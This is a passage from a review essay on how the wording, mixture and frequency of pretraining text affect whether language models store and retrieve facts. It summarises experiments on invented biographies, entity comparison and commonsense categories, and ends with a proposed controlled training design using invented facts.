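The rest of the training text also affected whether one biography was enough. Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five varied biographies each, and left the text about the first group unchanged. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities, the model correctly answered 86.8% of questions about the first group, compared with 4.4% when the celebrities were absent. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%. Replacing the celebrities with general text from a collection called WikiBook improved the model's English but not its answers.

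Questions had a similar effect if they were included in pretraining. When pretraining mixed the biographies with questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though the training text contained only one biography of each. But questions made up about 80% of the entries in that mixture, far more than in ordinary training text.

These results are a serious problem for diagnosing a failure by counting how often the training text mentions a fact. The same sentence about a person's employer was almost useless to one model and sufficient for another, because the two were trained on different text about other people.

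Several later studies support the main finding. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up that used text about 20 million people and a model with 1 billion parameters. They also cite another group's confirmation in a pretrained Llama model with 7 billion parameters. Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, derive a similar pattern mathematically for a much simpler model. In their analysis, facts can remain stored but inaccessible unless fine-tuning covers enough of the relations and sentence patterns through which the model learned them, though it doesn't have to revisit every fact.

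### Practice with a way of asking

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, separated learning a fact from learning to answer a particular kind of request for it. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries. In the first stage, they trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B.") and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, they gave both copies identical training on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

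Both copies completed more than 99% of the new facts correctly when prompted with "The capital of X is". When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form that neither stage had used, the first copy got 0.0% right and the second got 97.7%. These are averages over eight pairs of training runs. Making the second stage four times as long left the first copy at 0.0%.

The facts in the first stage hardly had to be relevant, or even true. When Jang and colleagues gave every country the wrong capital in that stage, the model still got 63.9% of the new capitals right in the list form. When the first stage used currencies instead of capitals, the model got 90.0% right. But the practice didn't carry over to every form. With "X's capital is", accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%. The last few words before the answer mattered most. Four of the five practice forms had a colon there, as did the list form.

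Adding one fixed direction to the first copy's hidden state just before the answer raised its accuracy on the list form from 0.0% to 92.1%. As with Nadaf's function vectors, one direction can't have supplied the individual capitals, so the result confirmed that the copy had stored them. The training text contained the facts but didn't give the model enough practice answering requests for them. Someone who tested the model only with the list form would have concluded that it lacked the facts.

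### Rewriting real documents

The effect of paraphrasing is much less clear for real documents than for biographies. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that earlier studies of invented biographical facts disagree about whether paraphrasing helps. In their own experiments, paraphrasing helped only at smaller batch sizes, where the model processed less text between weight updates. This may explain the disagreement.

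One study continued training OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 36 computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports published after the models' training data ended. It compared repeating the documents, paraphrasing them, and rewriting each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Each version provided the same number of tokens about the documents. The table shows multiple-choice scores, in percent, for the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original pretraining.

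| Text added to training | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions that follow from it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 41.3 |
| The original, repeated | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| The original, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3 | 49.2 |
| Only the rewritten versions | 42.3 | 50.9 |

The last model was not trained on the original documents, yet it answered more questions about them correctly than the models that were. It was worse than the others at predicting the exact words of a stated fact, so it hadn't simply memorised more.

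The rewritten versions may have helped because they explained things that the originals left implicit. GPT-5-mini wrote them and could add information about the subject that it had learned in training. Lee and colleagues checked for one version of this problem and found that the exact words of the answers appeared less often in the rewritten versions than in the originals. But a text can convey an answer in other words, which matters most for the second column, where the originals didn't state the answers.

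The gains are also far smaller than those in the biography experiments. All the OLMo-2 models had already been trained on trillions of tokens of varied text, so they may have resembled the model trained on text about celebrities. The benefit of rewriting grew with model size, and the 1-billion-parameter model gained little. For everyday facts, the results suggest that paraphrasing "a car must be at the car wash to be washed" would help less than describing people who bring their cars, forget them or turn back for them.

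### Facts and practice in combining them

A model may know two facts but be unable to combine them. To distinguish knowing facts from being able to combine them, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, built a small world of 32 people and 32 relations. This makes 1,024 facts, such as "Nevaeh Tristan Kay's assessor is Jesse Alexis McCann". The text states each fact in a single sentence. It also includes worked examples that answer, step by step, questions involving two to four relations, such as who Kay's assessor's trainer is. The researchers kept some facts out of the worked examples, and half of the test questions required at least one of those facts.

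In one experiment, researchers trained models of 12 million parameters on different proportions of worked examples and single facts, three times for each proportion. On questions that required a withheld fact, mixtures did better than either kind of text alone at every chain length. Models trained only on worked examples and models trained only on single facts gave wrong answers to the same questions for different reasons. The first group had never read some of the facts they needed, while the second had read them all but had no practice in combining them. The results for the mixtures also show that a model can practise combining some facts and then apply the skill to facts it has read only on their own.

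The model trained on single facts had never seen a question, so it may have failed because of the format, as Jang and colleagues' first model did, rather than because of the reasoning. A fairer comparison would have included questions that need only one fact.

The length of the chain had a surprising effect. One might expect longer chains to call for more worked examples, but questions with four steps favoured a larger share of single facts. Huang and colleagues explain that long examples use up more of a fixed training budget. They derived the same trend for a simplified model, in which the best weight to give single facts approaches

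$$\beta = \frac{1}{2 - z + \sqrt{z^2 - z + 1}}, \qquad z = L(1-q)$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $q$ is the share of facts kept out of the worked examples. With 30% of the facts kept out, the best weight is 0.54 for two steps and 0.60 for four. If 70% are kept out, the weight for four steps falls to 0.52, because worked examples that cover few facts leave the model with more to learn about combining them.

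In a more realistic test, they trained models of 150 million parameters on general mathematical web text and worked problems in varying proportions. The models predicted solutions to school arithmetic problems best when worked problems made up 20% of the text. Models trained on worked problems alone did by far the worst, but their training repeated the same problems up to 36 times. This test can't tell missing facts from missing practice, because the researchers didn't control which facts each collection contained.

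Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2022), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested whether a model combines commonsense facts during training, rather than when it answers a question. They trained BERT from scratch and paused every 50,000 steps to give it a single update on text that included a premise such as "birds can fly". They then checked whether the update had made "robins can fly" more probable, and compared the change with that for a control such as "robins can swim". By the end of training, the premise raised the probability of the right conclusion no more than that of the control. They concluded that BERT had learned such facts from words that appear together rather than by inferring them.

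That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Porada and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one kind of inference, with only one update per premise. BERT may also have learned the premises already, in which case training on them again would have added little. When the researchers fine-tuned the finished model to judge whether such inferences were true, it was right 89% of the time. BERT could therefore learn to make the inference, even if training on a premise didn't lead it to store the conclusion.

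### When a model stops guessing and starts comparing

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, varied how many examples of a task a model saw in training and observed how it behaved before it had seen enough. In their main task, the model had to say which of two countries is larger. They trained models of 163 million parameters on about 1.1 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they mixed sentences comparing the areas of two countries. These sentences made up 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1% of the text, and the researchers trained three models at each level.

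A model can choose between France and Brazil in several ways. It might pick France because people write about France more often, or because the question mentions France first. Or it might compare the areas and pick Brazil. To tell which method a model was using, Chan and colleagues fitted a regression to its choices:

$$p(\text{chooses the first country}) = \sigma\!\left(b + w_f \log\frac{n_1}{n_2} + w_v \log\frac{v_1}{v_2}\right)$$

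Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the number of times each country has appeared in training so far, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are their areas. Every pair appears in both orders, so the constant $b$ captures a preference for the country in one position. The importance of each term is how many percentage points the regression's accuracy drops without it.

At all four levels, the models initially favored the country that appeared more often in their training text, but this tendency faded within the first 1,000 of about 7,500 training steps. Their later behavior depended on the text. The sentence counts in the table are estimates that assume about 20 tokens per sentence.

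| Share of comparison sentences | Sentences in one pass through the text | What guided the choice afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Position, until the end |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | Position, until the end |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | Position, then increasingly area from about step 2,500 |
| 1% | 500,000 | Area, within the first 1,000 steps |

The models therefore compared correctly only at the two highest levels. Since nothing else differed, the amount of comparison text determined whether these models learned the task.

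The comparison sentences exactly matched the test questions and covered the same countries, so the models could have memorised the answers. To check this, Chan and colleagues trained another model at the 1% level and left out a random fifth of the pairs (4,644 of 23,220). Area came to guide the model's choices about as strongly on those pairs as on the pairs in its training text, which rules out memorising each pair as the main explanation at the 1% level. They report no such check at 0.1%, the lowest level at which the models learned the task.

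The check also doesn't rule out that the model learned the answers from other comparisons. Each country still appeared in about 170 of these on average, so a model could learn that Brazil is usually the larger and Luxembourg usually the smaller without using what the ordinary text conveyed about their areas. Chan and colleagues added the comparisons partly because models this small can't reliably learn facts about less common countries from ordinary text. The added sentences may therefore have supplied both the facts and the practice in comparing them, so we can't tell from the experiment which was missing at 0.01%. Leaving some countries out of the comparisons altogether would have helped to separate the two, as would a differently worded test, since Jang and colleagues' results depended strongly on the last few words.

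Chan and colleagues also followed OLMo-2 models through their training on natural text, with no added comparisons. The 1- and 7-billion-parameter models never came to rely on area. The 13-billion-parameter model did so after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model after about 400 billion. Training text with too few comparisons for a small model may therefore be sufficient for a larger one.

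Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how the models chose their answers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.1% after 5 billion tokens and 64.7% at the end of training, after nearly 4 trillion, but over that time it stopped choosing the more familiar country and came to favour the country in a particular position. Familiarity predicts area fairly well because people tend to write more about large countries, so a model can score well above chance by choosing the more familiar country, without comparing areas.

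### Everyday knowledge about categories

The experiment closest to commonsense concerns facts such as that aeroplanes are fast. Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026), in *LECAT*, tested whether models apply such facts flexibly. A red aeroplane is still fast, but one with a broken engine is not. For each fact, they compared how readily a model continues different openings with the word "fast". The score for an opening $x$ is

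$$G(x) = \log p(\text{fast} \mid x) - \log p(\text{most likely next token} \mid x)$$

so it is 0 if "fast" is the model's first choice and negative otherwise. The scores should fall in this order:

| Opening | Kind of context |
|---|---|
| Airplanes with strong engines are… | Strengthening |
| Airplanes are… | None |
| Red airplanes are… | Irrelevant |
| Airplanes with broken engines are… | Weakening |
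| Slow airplanes are… | Contradictory |

Mun and colleagues tested 12 open models, with 14 million to 32 billion parameters, on 199 pairs of a category and a feature. Larger models were better at ranking the plain statement at least about as high as the one with an irrelevant detail (71.4% of pairs for the smallest model, 95.5% for two of the larger ones). But they were worse at ranking the strengthening context above the plain statement, with the rate falling from 81.9% to about 50%, which is chance. At every size, the models did little better or worse than chance at ranking irrelevant contexts above weakening ones. They ranked weakening contexts above contradictory ones in only 10–24% of pairs.

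These scores measure how text is likely to continue, which may differ from how a model would answer a question. "Slow airplanes are" may make "fast" more probable simply because the two words often appear together. Mun and colleagues checked the scores against a language model's judgements of longer continuations and found close agreement, but those continuations are also predictions of text, not answers to questions. Another weakness is that 50 of the 199 pairs are stereotypes about nationalities or genders, such as that the Japanese are hardworking, so a model that fails to apply them consistently isn't lacking a fact.

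Mun and colleagues then looked for a link between the scores and the training text. They measured how much more often than chance a category and feature appear in the same document, and had a language model sort thousands of excerpts by how they express the fact. The correlations were weak. Only two remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and the larger was 0.16, which accounts for less than 3% of the variation. They suggest that plain repetition of a fact makes models less flexible, but none of the correlations behind that suggestion was significant.

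A direct test used models of 68 million parameters trained on simple children's stories, with added stories about two invented categories: valins, who are poor, and pezzdens, which are fast. Some models were trained only on added stories that stated the rule plainly, and others only on stories about individual examples, exceptions, or contexts that strengthen or weaken the rule. Two models were trained on a mixture of all of these, one of them in order from easy to hard. The table shows how often four of the models ordered each pair of contexts correctly.

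| Added stories | Strengthening above plain | Plain at least equal to irrelevant | Irrelevant above weakening | Weakening above contradictory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| Individual examples | 0.29 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Strengthening and weakening contexts | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| All kinds, from easy to hard | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

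The shuffled mixture had the highest average, at 0.51, and stories about exceptions had the lowest, at about 0.41. A model trained only on those stories ranked the plain statement of the rule at least as high as the irrelevant context only 17% of the time. This matters for reporting bias, because people tend to write about the exceptions. But real text includes other mentions too, and models trained on the mixtures, which also contained exceptions, did much better.

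Mun and colleagues conclude that diverse text produces more flexible knowledge. The averages support this only weakly, because they differ by just a few points and random guessing would score 0.50. The uncertainty ranges reflect variation between checkpoints late in a single training run, so another run might rank the kinds of text differently. Mun and colleagues also tested only two categories.

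The differences within the columns are much larger and probably do reflect the text. Some are unsurprising, since a model that has read "valins are poor" thousands of times will rate that sentence above one about valins with no coins. The researchers had also removed the words "poor" and "fast" from the ordinary stories and told the model that wrote the added stories to use each word only for its own category. A model that read only plain statements therefore had little chance to learn that a lack of coins makes anyone poor, whereas people who know that aeroplanes are fast also know from other experience what engines do. The model's inflexibility may come from not knowing what "poor" means rather than from how often it read the rule.

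### How far the results reach

The biography experiments show that the wording and order of text can determine whether a model can use a fact that the text states, but they don't measure how often this happens in models trained on the web. Few real facts appear only in a single passage that is repeated hundreds of times, and the celebrity result suggests that varied text on similar subjects helps models use even those facts to some extent. GPT-5's failures on Calderon and colleagues' reverse questions suggest that a milder form of the problem persists in large models.

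Invented facts are also arbitrary. Nothing else about Anya Briar Forger, one of the invented people, implies that she works for Meta, so a model that can't retrieve her employer can't infer it either. Everyday facts can more often be inferred from other facts, so the evidence about combining facts is the most relevant to commonsense. That evidence is also among the most limited, because it comes mainly from very small models and, in Huang and colleagues' language experiment, a world of 32 people.

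Findings about how much text a model needs don't carry over from one model size to another. Chan and colleagues' small models learned to compare countries when comparison sentences made up 0.1% of the text, but larger models learned without any added sentences. Lee and colleagues' rewritten documents barely helped the smallest model and helped larger ones more. Most of these models also had neither the further training that turns a pretrained model into a chat assistant nor a chance to reason before answering. Either might fix a failure that the pretraining text caused, or introduce a new one.

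The test questions in these experiments named what the model had to retrieve. They gave a person and an attribute, a chain of relations to follow, or two countries and the quantity to compare. This is the biggest difference from a question like the car wash one, which doesn't mention that the car has to be there. None of the experiments varied how often the training text showed people noticing something nobody had asked about.

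## Designing a controlled comparison across training mixtures

A decisive comparison would separately vary whether the training text states an everyday kind of fact and whether it shows people acting on such a fact, and would examine each model's hidden states as well as its answers. None of the experiments with invented facts varied these two things separately.

### An early attempt with BERT

Da and Kasai (2019), in *Cracking the Contextual Commonsense Code*, looked for gaps in what BERT represented and then added text to fill them. They took 597 attributes that people had listed for everyday objects and turned each object-attribute pair into a short sentence, such as "A shirt is made of cotton." For each attribute, they trained a simple classifier on BERT's output for all but one object, then tested it on that object. The median F1 score was 82.7 out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GloVe,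 an older method that gives each word a single fixed list of numbers. BERT scored perfectly on attributes such as growing on trees. It did worse on being chewy and having a strong smell, which people seldom write about, but also on being a toy, which people often mention.

For the extra text, they used RACE, a collection of exam passages with multiple-choice questions. About 44,000 of its 98,000 items shared a word with one of the weak attributes. They trained BERT further on those items and then fine-tuned it on MCScript 2.0, a test about everyday activities such as making orange juice.

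| Added text | Accuracy on MCScript 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 82.3 |
| All of RACE, 98,000 items | 84.3 |
| 44,000 items chosen at random | 84.0 |
| 44,000 items that matched weak attributes | 84.5 |

Da and Kasai conclude that their selection worked, because the half of RACE they matched to BERT's weaknesses did as well as the whole. But a random half gained 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the selected half. That 0.5-point difference is too small to interpret without repeated runs, which they don't report. Even on a test of 4,000 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 0.6 points.

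The random sample was an important control. Without it, the whole gain would have seemed to come from filling the gaps, when most of it probably came from further training or from practice on passages that resemble the test.

They also didn't probe BERT again after adding the text, so we don't know whether it represented chewiness any better. The matching was loose, since a passage about a strong wind would count as relevant to having a strong smell. They also found no clear pattern when they compared the attribute scores with BERT's accuracy on 193 related questions.

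Their argument that BERT lacked the information, and that the classifier wasn't at fault, is also weak. Their evidence is that the median score rose to 90.7 when the classifier also received relations from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. But a relation linking an object to an attribute would help the classifier even if BERT encoded the information in a form the classifier couldn't use.

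### What has to stay the same

The models in a comparison need the same architecture, or a difference in their answers could come from the number or arrangement of their layers. They also need the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer from the training text, so two mixtures could produce tokenizers that split "locked out" differently, which would make the models' probabilities hard to compare.

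The runs should also use the same number of training tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate affects how much each piece of text changes the weights, and it usually falls towards the end of training. A passage can therefore have a different effect early in training than late, so the passages under test should appear at the same positions in every run.

Each version of the text needs several runs with different seeds, which determine the random starting weights. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on the same mixture. The models' accuracy on invented facts averaged 27.5%, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. Runs can differ even with the same seed. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) got different results from runs with the same starting weights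 and the same text in the same order, which they attributed to splitting the work across several processors.

At least two model sizes are necessary because a change in the text can help one size and hurt another. *The Magic Correlations* (Fan, Paparas and colleagues, 2026) compared a web collection filtered for educational content with a lightly filtered one. With the educational collection, models with 240 million parameters averaged 5.0 points higher on four tests of judging whether one sentence follows from another, but models with 1 billion averaged 4.4 points lower. Some of the reversal may be noise, since one of the tests has only 56 questions. The mixtures also used different collections of code.

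### More of one text means less of another

When the number of training tokens is fixed, adding one kind of text means removing another, so it is hard to tell which change caused a result.

Fan and colleagues trained nine models at each size, combining three web collections with three sets of proportions.

| | Web text | Code | Reference material (Wikipedia, papers etc.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly web | 65% | 25% | 10% |
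| Balanced | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Mostly code | 25% | 45% | 30% |

In the 1-billion-parameter models, the share of code in the training data correlated at −0.94 with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and at −0.77 with accuracy on PIQA, a test of how to do everyday physical tasks. These figures come from the text, but the plot's caption gives −0.80 for HellaSwag at this size and −0.94 for the smaller models. Fan and colleagues suggest that code may weaken physical reasoning because it doesn't describe the physical world.

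The experiment can't show that code was responsible. Each of the three shares changed by a constant amount from one mixture to the next, so any score that correlates at −0.94 with code must also correlate at −0.94 with reference material and at +0.94 with web text. The models with the most code had less than half as much web text as those with the least, and web text contains most of the descriptions of everyday activity. Having less of it would explain the lower scores at least as well as having more code.

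Accuracy on three other commonsense tests rose with the share of code, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. But with only nine models, a correlation must reach about 0.67 before chance is an unlikely explanation. A correlation near −1 means that accuracy fell steadily, but the drop may still be small.

In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) separated the effect of adding code from the effect of removing ordinary language. They trained models of 374 million parameters, with five seeds for each mixture. The table shows the token counts, in billions, for the comparisons at 50% code.

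| | Language | Code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No code | 132 | 0 | 132 |
| Code replaces language | 66 | 66 | 132 |
| Code added to the language | 132 | 132 | 264 |
| More language instead | 264 | 0 | 264 |

The third row matters most for displacement, because those models train on as much language as the models without code. The fourth row controls for their longer training.

Accuracy on some knowledge questions, such as how many legs a horse has, fell as the share of code rose, whether the code replaced language or was added to it, so lost text can't be the only cause. A model with limited capacity may store less about horses if it must also store a lot about programming. However, Petty and colleagues chose these tasks by searching a collection of about 200 for ones where accuracy fell, which weakens the evidence. Across all the multiple-choice tasks, with the total amount of training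 data held constant, code made the effects more varied and helped the tasks that gained most, but had no detectable effect on the average.

A comparison about everyday facts can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the added text small and constant in size. If one model's training text states a fact, the other's should have a passage in the same place, of the same length and about the same things, that leaves the fact out.

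### Why a small amount of text may do nothing

A model may learn almost nothing from a kind of text until that text exceeds a certain share of the training mixture. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies of 320,000 people with educational web text and trained 70-million-parameter models on 32 billion tokens. They tested whether the models could correctly complete the start of a sentence with a fact from the biographies, a task on which guessing would score about 0.4%.

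| Biographies' share of the text | Facts recalled (%) |
|---|---|
| 10–20% | 0.4 |
| 25% | 0.8 |
| 30% | 7.3 |
| 35% | 27.5 |
| 40% | 40.4 |
| 45% | 58.1 |

More training hardly helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the training text, a model trained on each one about 3,000 times still recalled almost none of them. Allen-Zhu and Li, by contrast, trained their models only on biographies, so no other text competed with the facts.

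Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating the model as a container of limited size. Suppose biographies make up a share $r$ of the text, and a particular fact comes up with probability $p$ within them. Storing one more bit about the biographies then lowers the average loss by $rp$. Storing one more bit about the web text also lowers it, but by less and less as the model's capacity $M$ grows, because the most useful patterns come first. If the loss on web text falls as $C + AM^{-\alpha}$, the biographies become worth storing only when

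$$rp > (1-r)\,A\alpha M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

The right-hand side is smaller for a larger model, which therefore has room to store rarer facts. When $r$ is small, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is roughly proportional to $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 for their text, and they measured 1.15. At the measured rate, a model with 1 billion parameters would learn facts that are about eight times rarer than those a model with 163 million could learn.

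If this is right, then below the threshold the text mentions the fact too rarely and the model is also too small, so either more mentions or a larger model would fix the failure. The theory assumes that the facts and the web text share no information. That is reasonable for an invented person's birthday but wrong for everyday facts, since ordinary writing about doors and keys supports the conclusion that a locked-out person can't reach the drawer. Everyday facts may therefore have lower or less abrupt thresholds.

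Gu and colleagues also found a threshold for a skill when they mixed in worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points. One model that learned the method had read fewer than 5% of the possible problems, so it hadn't simply memorised the answers. Examples of people acting on everyday facts might likewise have no visible effect until there are enough of them.

Because of thresholds, removing text can even improve a model. Gu and colleagues trained models of 410 million parameters on text that included 1.28 million biographies, and recall was close to zero. When they discarded half of the biographies and repeated the rest more often to fill the same share of the text, recall rose to 37.5% of the full set. Deleting documents to test whether they matter could therefore produce the opposite of the expected result, unless the design controls how often each remaining fact appears.

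Comparing a single amount of added text with none is also risky because an intermediate amount may work best. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, trained models on programming text, keeping 70% of it fixed and drawing the other 30% from up to three sources. The table shows mixtures of two of these sources, invented exercises and coding instructions. Each model received the same fine-tuning and then made 20 attempts at each of 164 programming problems.

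| Instructions' share of the variable text | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 0% (exercises only) | 26 (15.9%) |
| 25% | 31 (18.9%) |
| 50% | 34 (20.7%) |
| 75% | 37 (22.6%) |
| 100% | 32 (19.5%) |

The fourth row suggests that a modest share of the exercises helps, although comparing only the first and last rows would suggest that they were useless. But the differences are small. The model trained on the best mixture solved only five more problems than the one trained on instructions alone, and the reported uncertainty covers the choice of problems but not variation between training runs.

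Rubin also shows why improvement on the added text is a poor measure of success. For 10 of the 12 exercises (six after correcting for the number of tests), models trained on more examples improved more at predicting the answers. But the model whose variable part of the training data contained only exercises solved one fewer problem than a model with no added source. Similarly, a model might get better at predicting sentences about car washes without getting better at telling people to drive to one.

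### Why the facts have to be invented

Deleting every statement of an everyday fact may not keep a model from learning it. Misra and Mahowald (2024) showed the same for grammar in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*. They removed all sentences containing phrases like "a beautiful five days" from a training text and trained new models on the rest. The models still learned the construction better than scrambled versions of it, apparently by generalising from related phrases such as "a few days".

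Many different passages can teach a model the same everyday fact. If a researcher deleted every passage about people locked out of their homes, the model could still learn about being locked out from text about shops that have closed for the night or cars with the keys inside. A correct answer would then show that the model didn't need the deleted passages, but not that it had answered without relevant training text. If the researcher uses an arbitrary invented fact instead, they can decide exactly which passages are relevant to it.

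### Changing part of a real model's training

Nadkarni and colleagues developed a procedure for real facts that doesn't require training from the beginning. It works on models such as OLMo 2, whose developers have published the training text in order, along with copies of the model saved during training (checkpoints). The researcher

1. selects questions that the model first answered correctly at a certain checkpoint and kept answering correctly afterwards,
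2. finds documents related to those questions in the text that the model read just before that checkpoint, and
3. replaces those documents with unrelated ones, goes back to the previous checkpoint and repeats the training from there.

In the main experiment, the questions concerned facts such as the capital of France, and the researchers replaced every document in that stretch of text that mentioned both names in a fact, such as France and Paris. Accuracy fell in the 1- and 7-billion-parameter models but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name brought accuracy down to that level, but this required replacing 17–44% of the documents. Accuracy on other questions hardly changed. When the researchers moved relevant documents earlier in training, the models learned more of the facts sooner.

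Nadkarni and colleagues also tried multiple-choice tests, where a pair of names can't be used to identify the relevant text. For each question, they used a standard search method to rank documents by the words shared with the question and its answer, then replaced the top 1,000. The table shows percent accuracy on the selected questions.

| | Retrained on the original text | Retrained with matches replaced |
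|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects), 1 billion parameters | 89.8 | 76.0 |
| MMLU, 7 billion | 84.8 | 46.8 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science), 1 billion | 88.7 | 70.2 |
| OpenBookQA, 7 billion | 78.0 | 65.3 |
| SciQ (science exams), 1 billion | 89.8 | 48.3 |
| SciQ, 7 billion | 80.6 | 50.6 |

The original model had answered all of these questions correctly at that checkpoint, but models retrained on exactly the same text got only 78–90% of them right. Comparing the altered 7-billion-parameter model with the original run would therefore show a fall of about 35 points on OpenBookQA. The fall is 12.7 points when the baseline is the model retrained on the same text, which is the fairer comparison.

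Displacement is a problem here too. For SciQ, the researchers replaced 10% to 21% of the documents, which presumably included a lot of science text. Some of the fall in performance may come from having less science text in general, rather than from losing the documents that matched the questions. Replacing the same number of science documents that don't match the questions would help to separate the two effects.

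To test a real everyday fact with this procedure, a researcher could replace training passages about people locked out of their homes and see whether the model needs more training to answer the paired questions about the drawer and the shed correctly. A clear delay would show that those passages contributed, but the lack of one would show very little, because the model might have learned the fact from earlier text or from passages the search missed. Nadkarni and colleagues changed only short stretches early in training, so their results concern when a model learns a fact, not whether the finished model has it.

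### A worked design

The following design is hypothetical. It uses invented services that someone can have done to an invented object. Having a dresk florred requires the dresk to be at the shop, while having it quined requires only its serial number. A script assigns the requirement at random, so neither the names nor the rest of the training text gives it away. The model has to complete a pair of sentences with "with" or "without":

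- Ana wants her dresk florred, so she sets off for the shop ___ the dresk.
- Ana wants her dresk quined, so she sets off for the shop ___ the dresk.

A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so guessing would get 25% of the pairs.

The comparison uses 400 services, half for testing and half for practice. The training text always states what the practice services require. It varies in two other ways, which gives four versions.

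| | Stories show people acting on the practice facts | No such stories |
|---|---|---|
| Text states the test facts | Facts and use | Facts only |
| Text withholds the test facts | Use only | Neither |

The stories have to be about the practice services. A story in which Ana turns back for her dresk on the way to the florrer would give the model both the test fact and an example of its use. A suitable story might have Tom turn back for his brint on the way to the veller, if the text states elsewhere that velling requires the brint to be there.

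Neutral passages replace the facts that a version omits. Where one version includes what florring requires, another might include the florrer's £12 charge and five o'clock closing time. Every version names each service equally often. Every version also contains the same ordinary sentences about people setting off with or without things, because Jang and colleagues found that training on a particular wording can determine whether a model retrieves a fact.

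With 500 passages of about 50 tokens for each service, the invented text comes to 10 million tokens. The remaining 1.09 billion tokens are ordinary text, identical in every run. Each service appears about once every 2 million tokens, compared with about once every 100 million for a biography near the threshold in Gu and colleagues' experiment. But their models trained for much longer, so researchers should do a trial run to check that 500 passages are enough.

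Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For models of 163 million parameters, the size that Chan and colleagues used, each run needs

$$6 \times (1.63 \times 10^{8}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. Four versions with three seeds each make 12 runs. Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter runs took 256 hours on one A100, a common processor for training models. At the same speed, each of these runs would take about 3.5 hours and all 12 about 42 hours.

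Three seeds are enough for large effects. If runs varied by about 3 points, as Gu and colleagues' did, a difference between two versions would have to exceed about 6 points to be convincing. Varying the wording in the biography experiments had an effect more than ten times that size.

The 12 runs test only the presence of facts and of examples. Further runs would cover the rest:

- **Frequency.** Repeat the two versions that state the test facts with 5 and then 50 statements per service instead of 500, and neutral passages in place of the others (12 runs).
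- **Wording.** Repeat the same two versions with every statement of a test fact in one stock sentence (6 runs).
- **Size.** Repeat the original 12 runs with 1 billion parameters.

The whole set would take about 360 hours, or about two weeks, on one A100. The larger models would train on only about one token per parameter, far fewer than developers normally use, so if they failed, they would be worth training for longer.

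### What to measure in every model

The paired sentences test whether the model uses the fact. The researcher should also test for the fact directly, for example by having the model complete "To have a dresk florred, you need the dresk's…" in several wordings. If the model can't follow the form of the questions, fine-tuning on the practice services can teach it that form without revealing any test fact.

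The researcher can then train a probe to detect the requirement from the hidden states, using sentences about the practice services, and test it on sentences about the test services. For models whose training text omitted the test facts, the probe should be right half the time. A higher score would mean that the names or the neutral passages revealed the requirement.

For the intervention, the researcher copies a hidden state from the direct question about florring into the sentence about Ana. If the model had wrongly chosen "without", it should now choose "with". A state copied from the direct question about quining should not cause this switch.

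The researcher should take all four measurements in the successful models too, to check that the probe and the copying work.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "right" means well above chance on the pairs of test services. The table omits models trained on text without the test facts, because they should score at chance under every explanation.

| Cause of the failure | Decisions after "facts and use" | Decisions after "facts only" | Direct questions and probe after "facts only" | Other signs |
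|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text lacked the fact | Right | Right | Succeed | Stating the fact is enough to fix the failure |
| The text lacked examples of use | Right | Wrong | Succeed | Copying in a state from the direct question corrects the decision |
| The text stated the fact too rarely | Right only with enough statements | Right only with enough statements | Succeed only with enough statements | The larger model needs fewer statements |
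| The text always used the same wording | Right only with varied wording | Right only with varied wording | Succeed only with varied wording | The model can still complete the stock sentence |
| The model was too small | Wrong | Wrong | Usually fail | The larger model succeeds on the same text |
| A deficit that neither text nor size explains | Wrong | Wrong | Fail | Both sizes fail with every amount and wording, even after longer training |

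Three of these causes can involve a representational deficit that comes from the training text, because the fact is missing, rare or worded only one way. Only a lack of examples leaves the fact stored and usable but unapplied. The last row describes the strongest form of deficit, though its cause could still be the architecture or the training objective.

Some results would fit more than one row.

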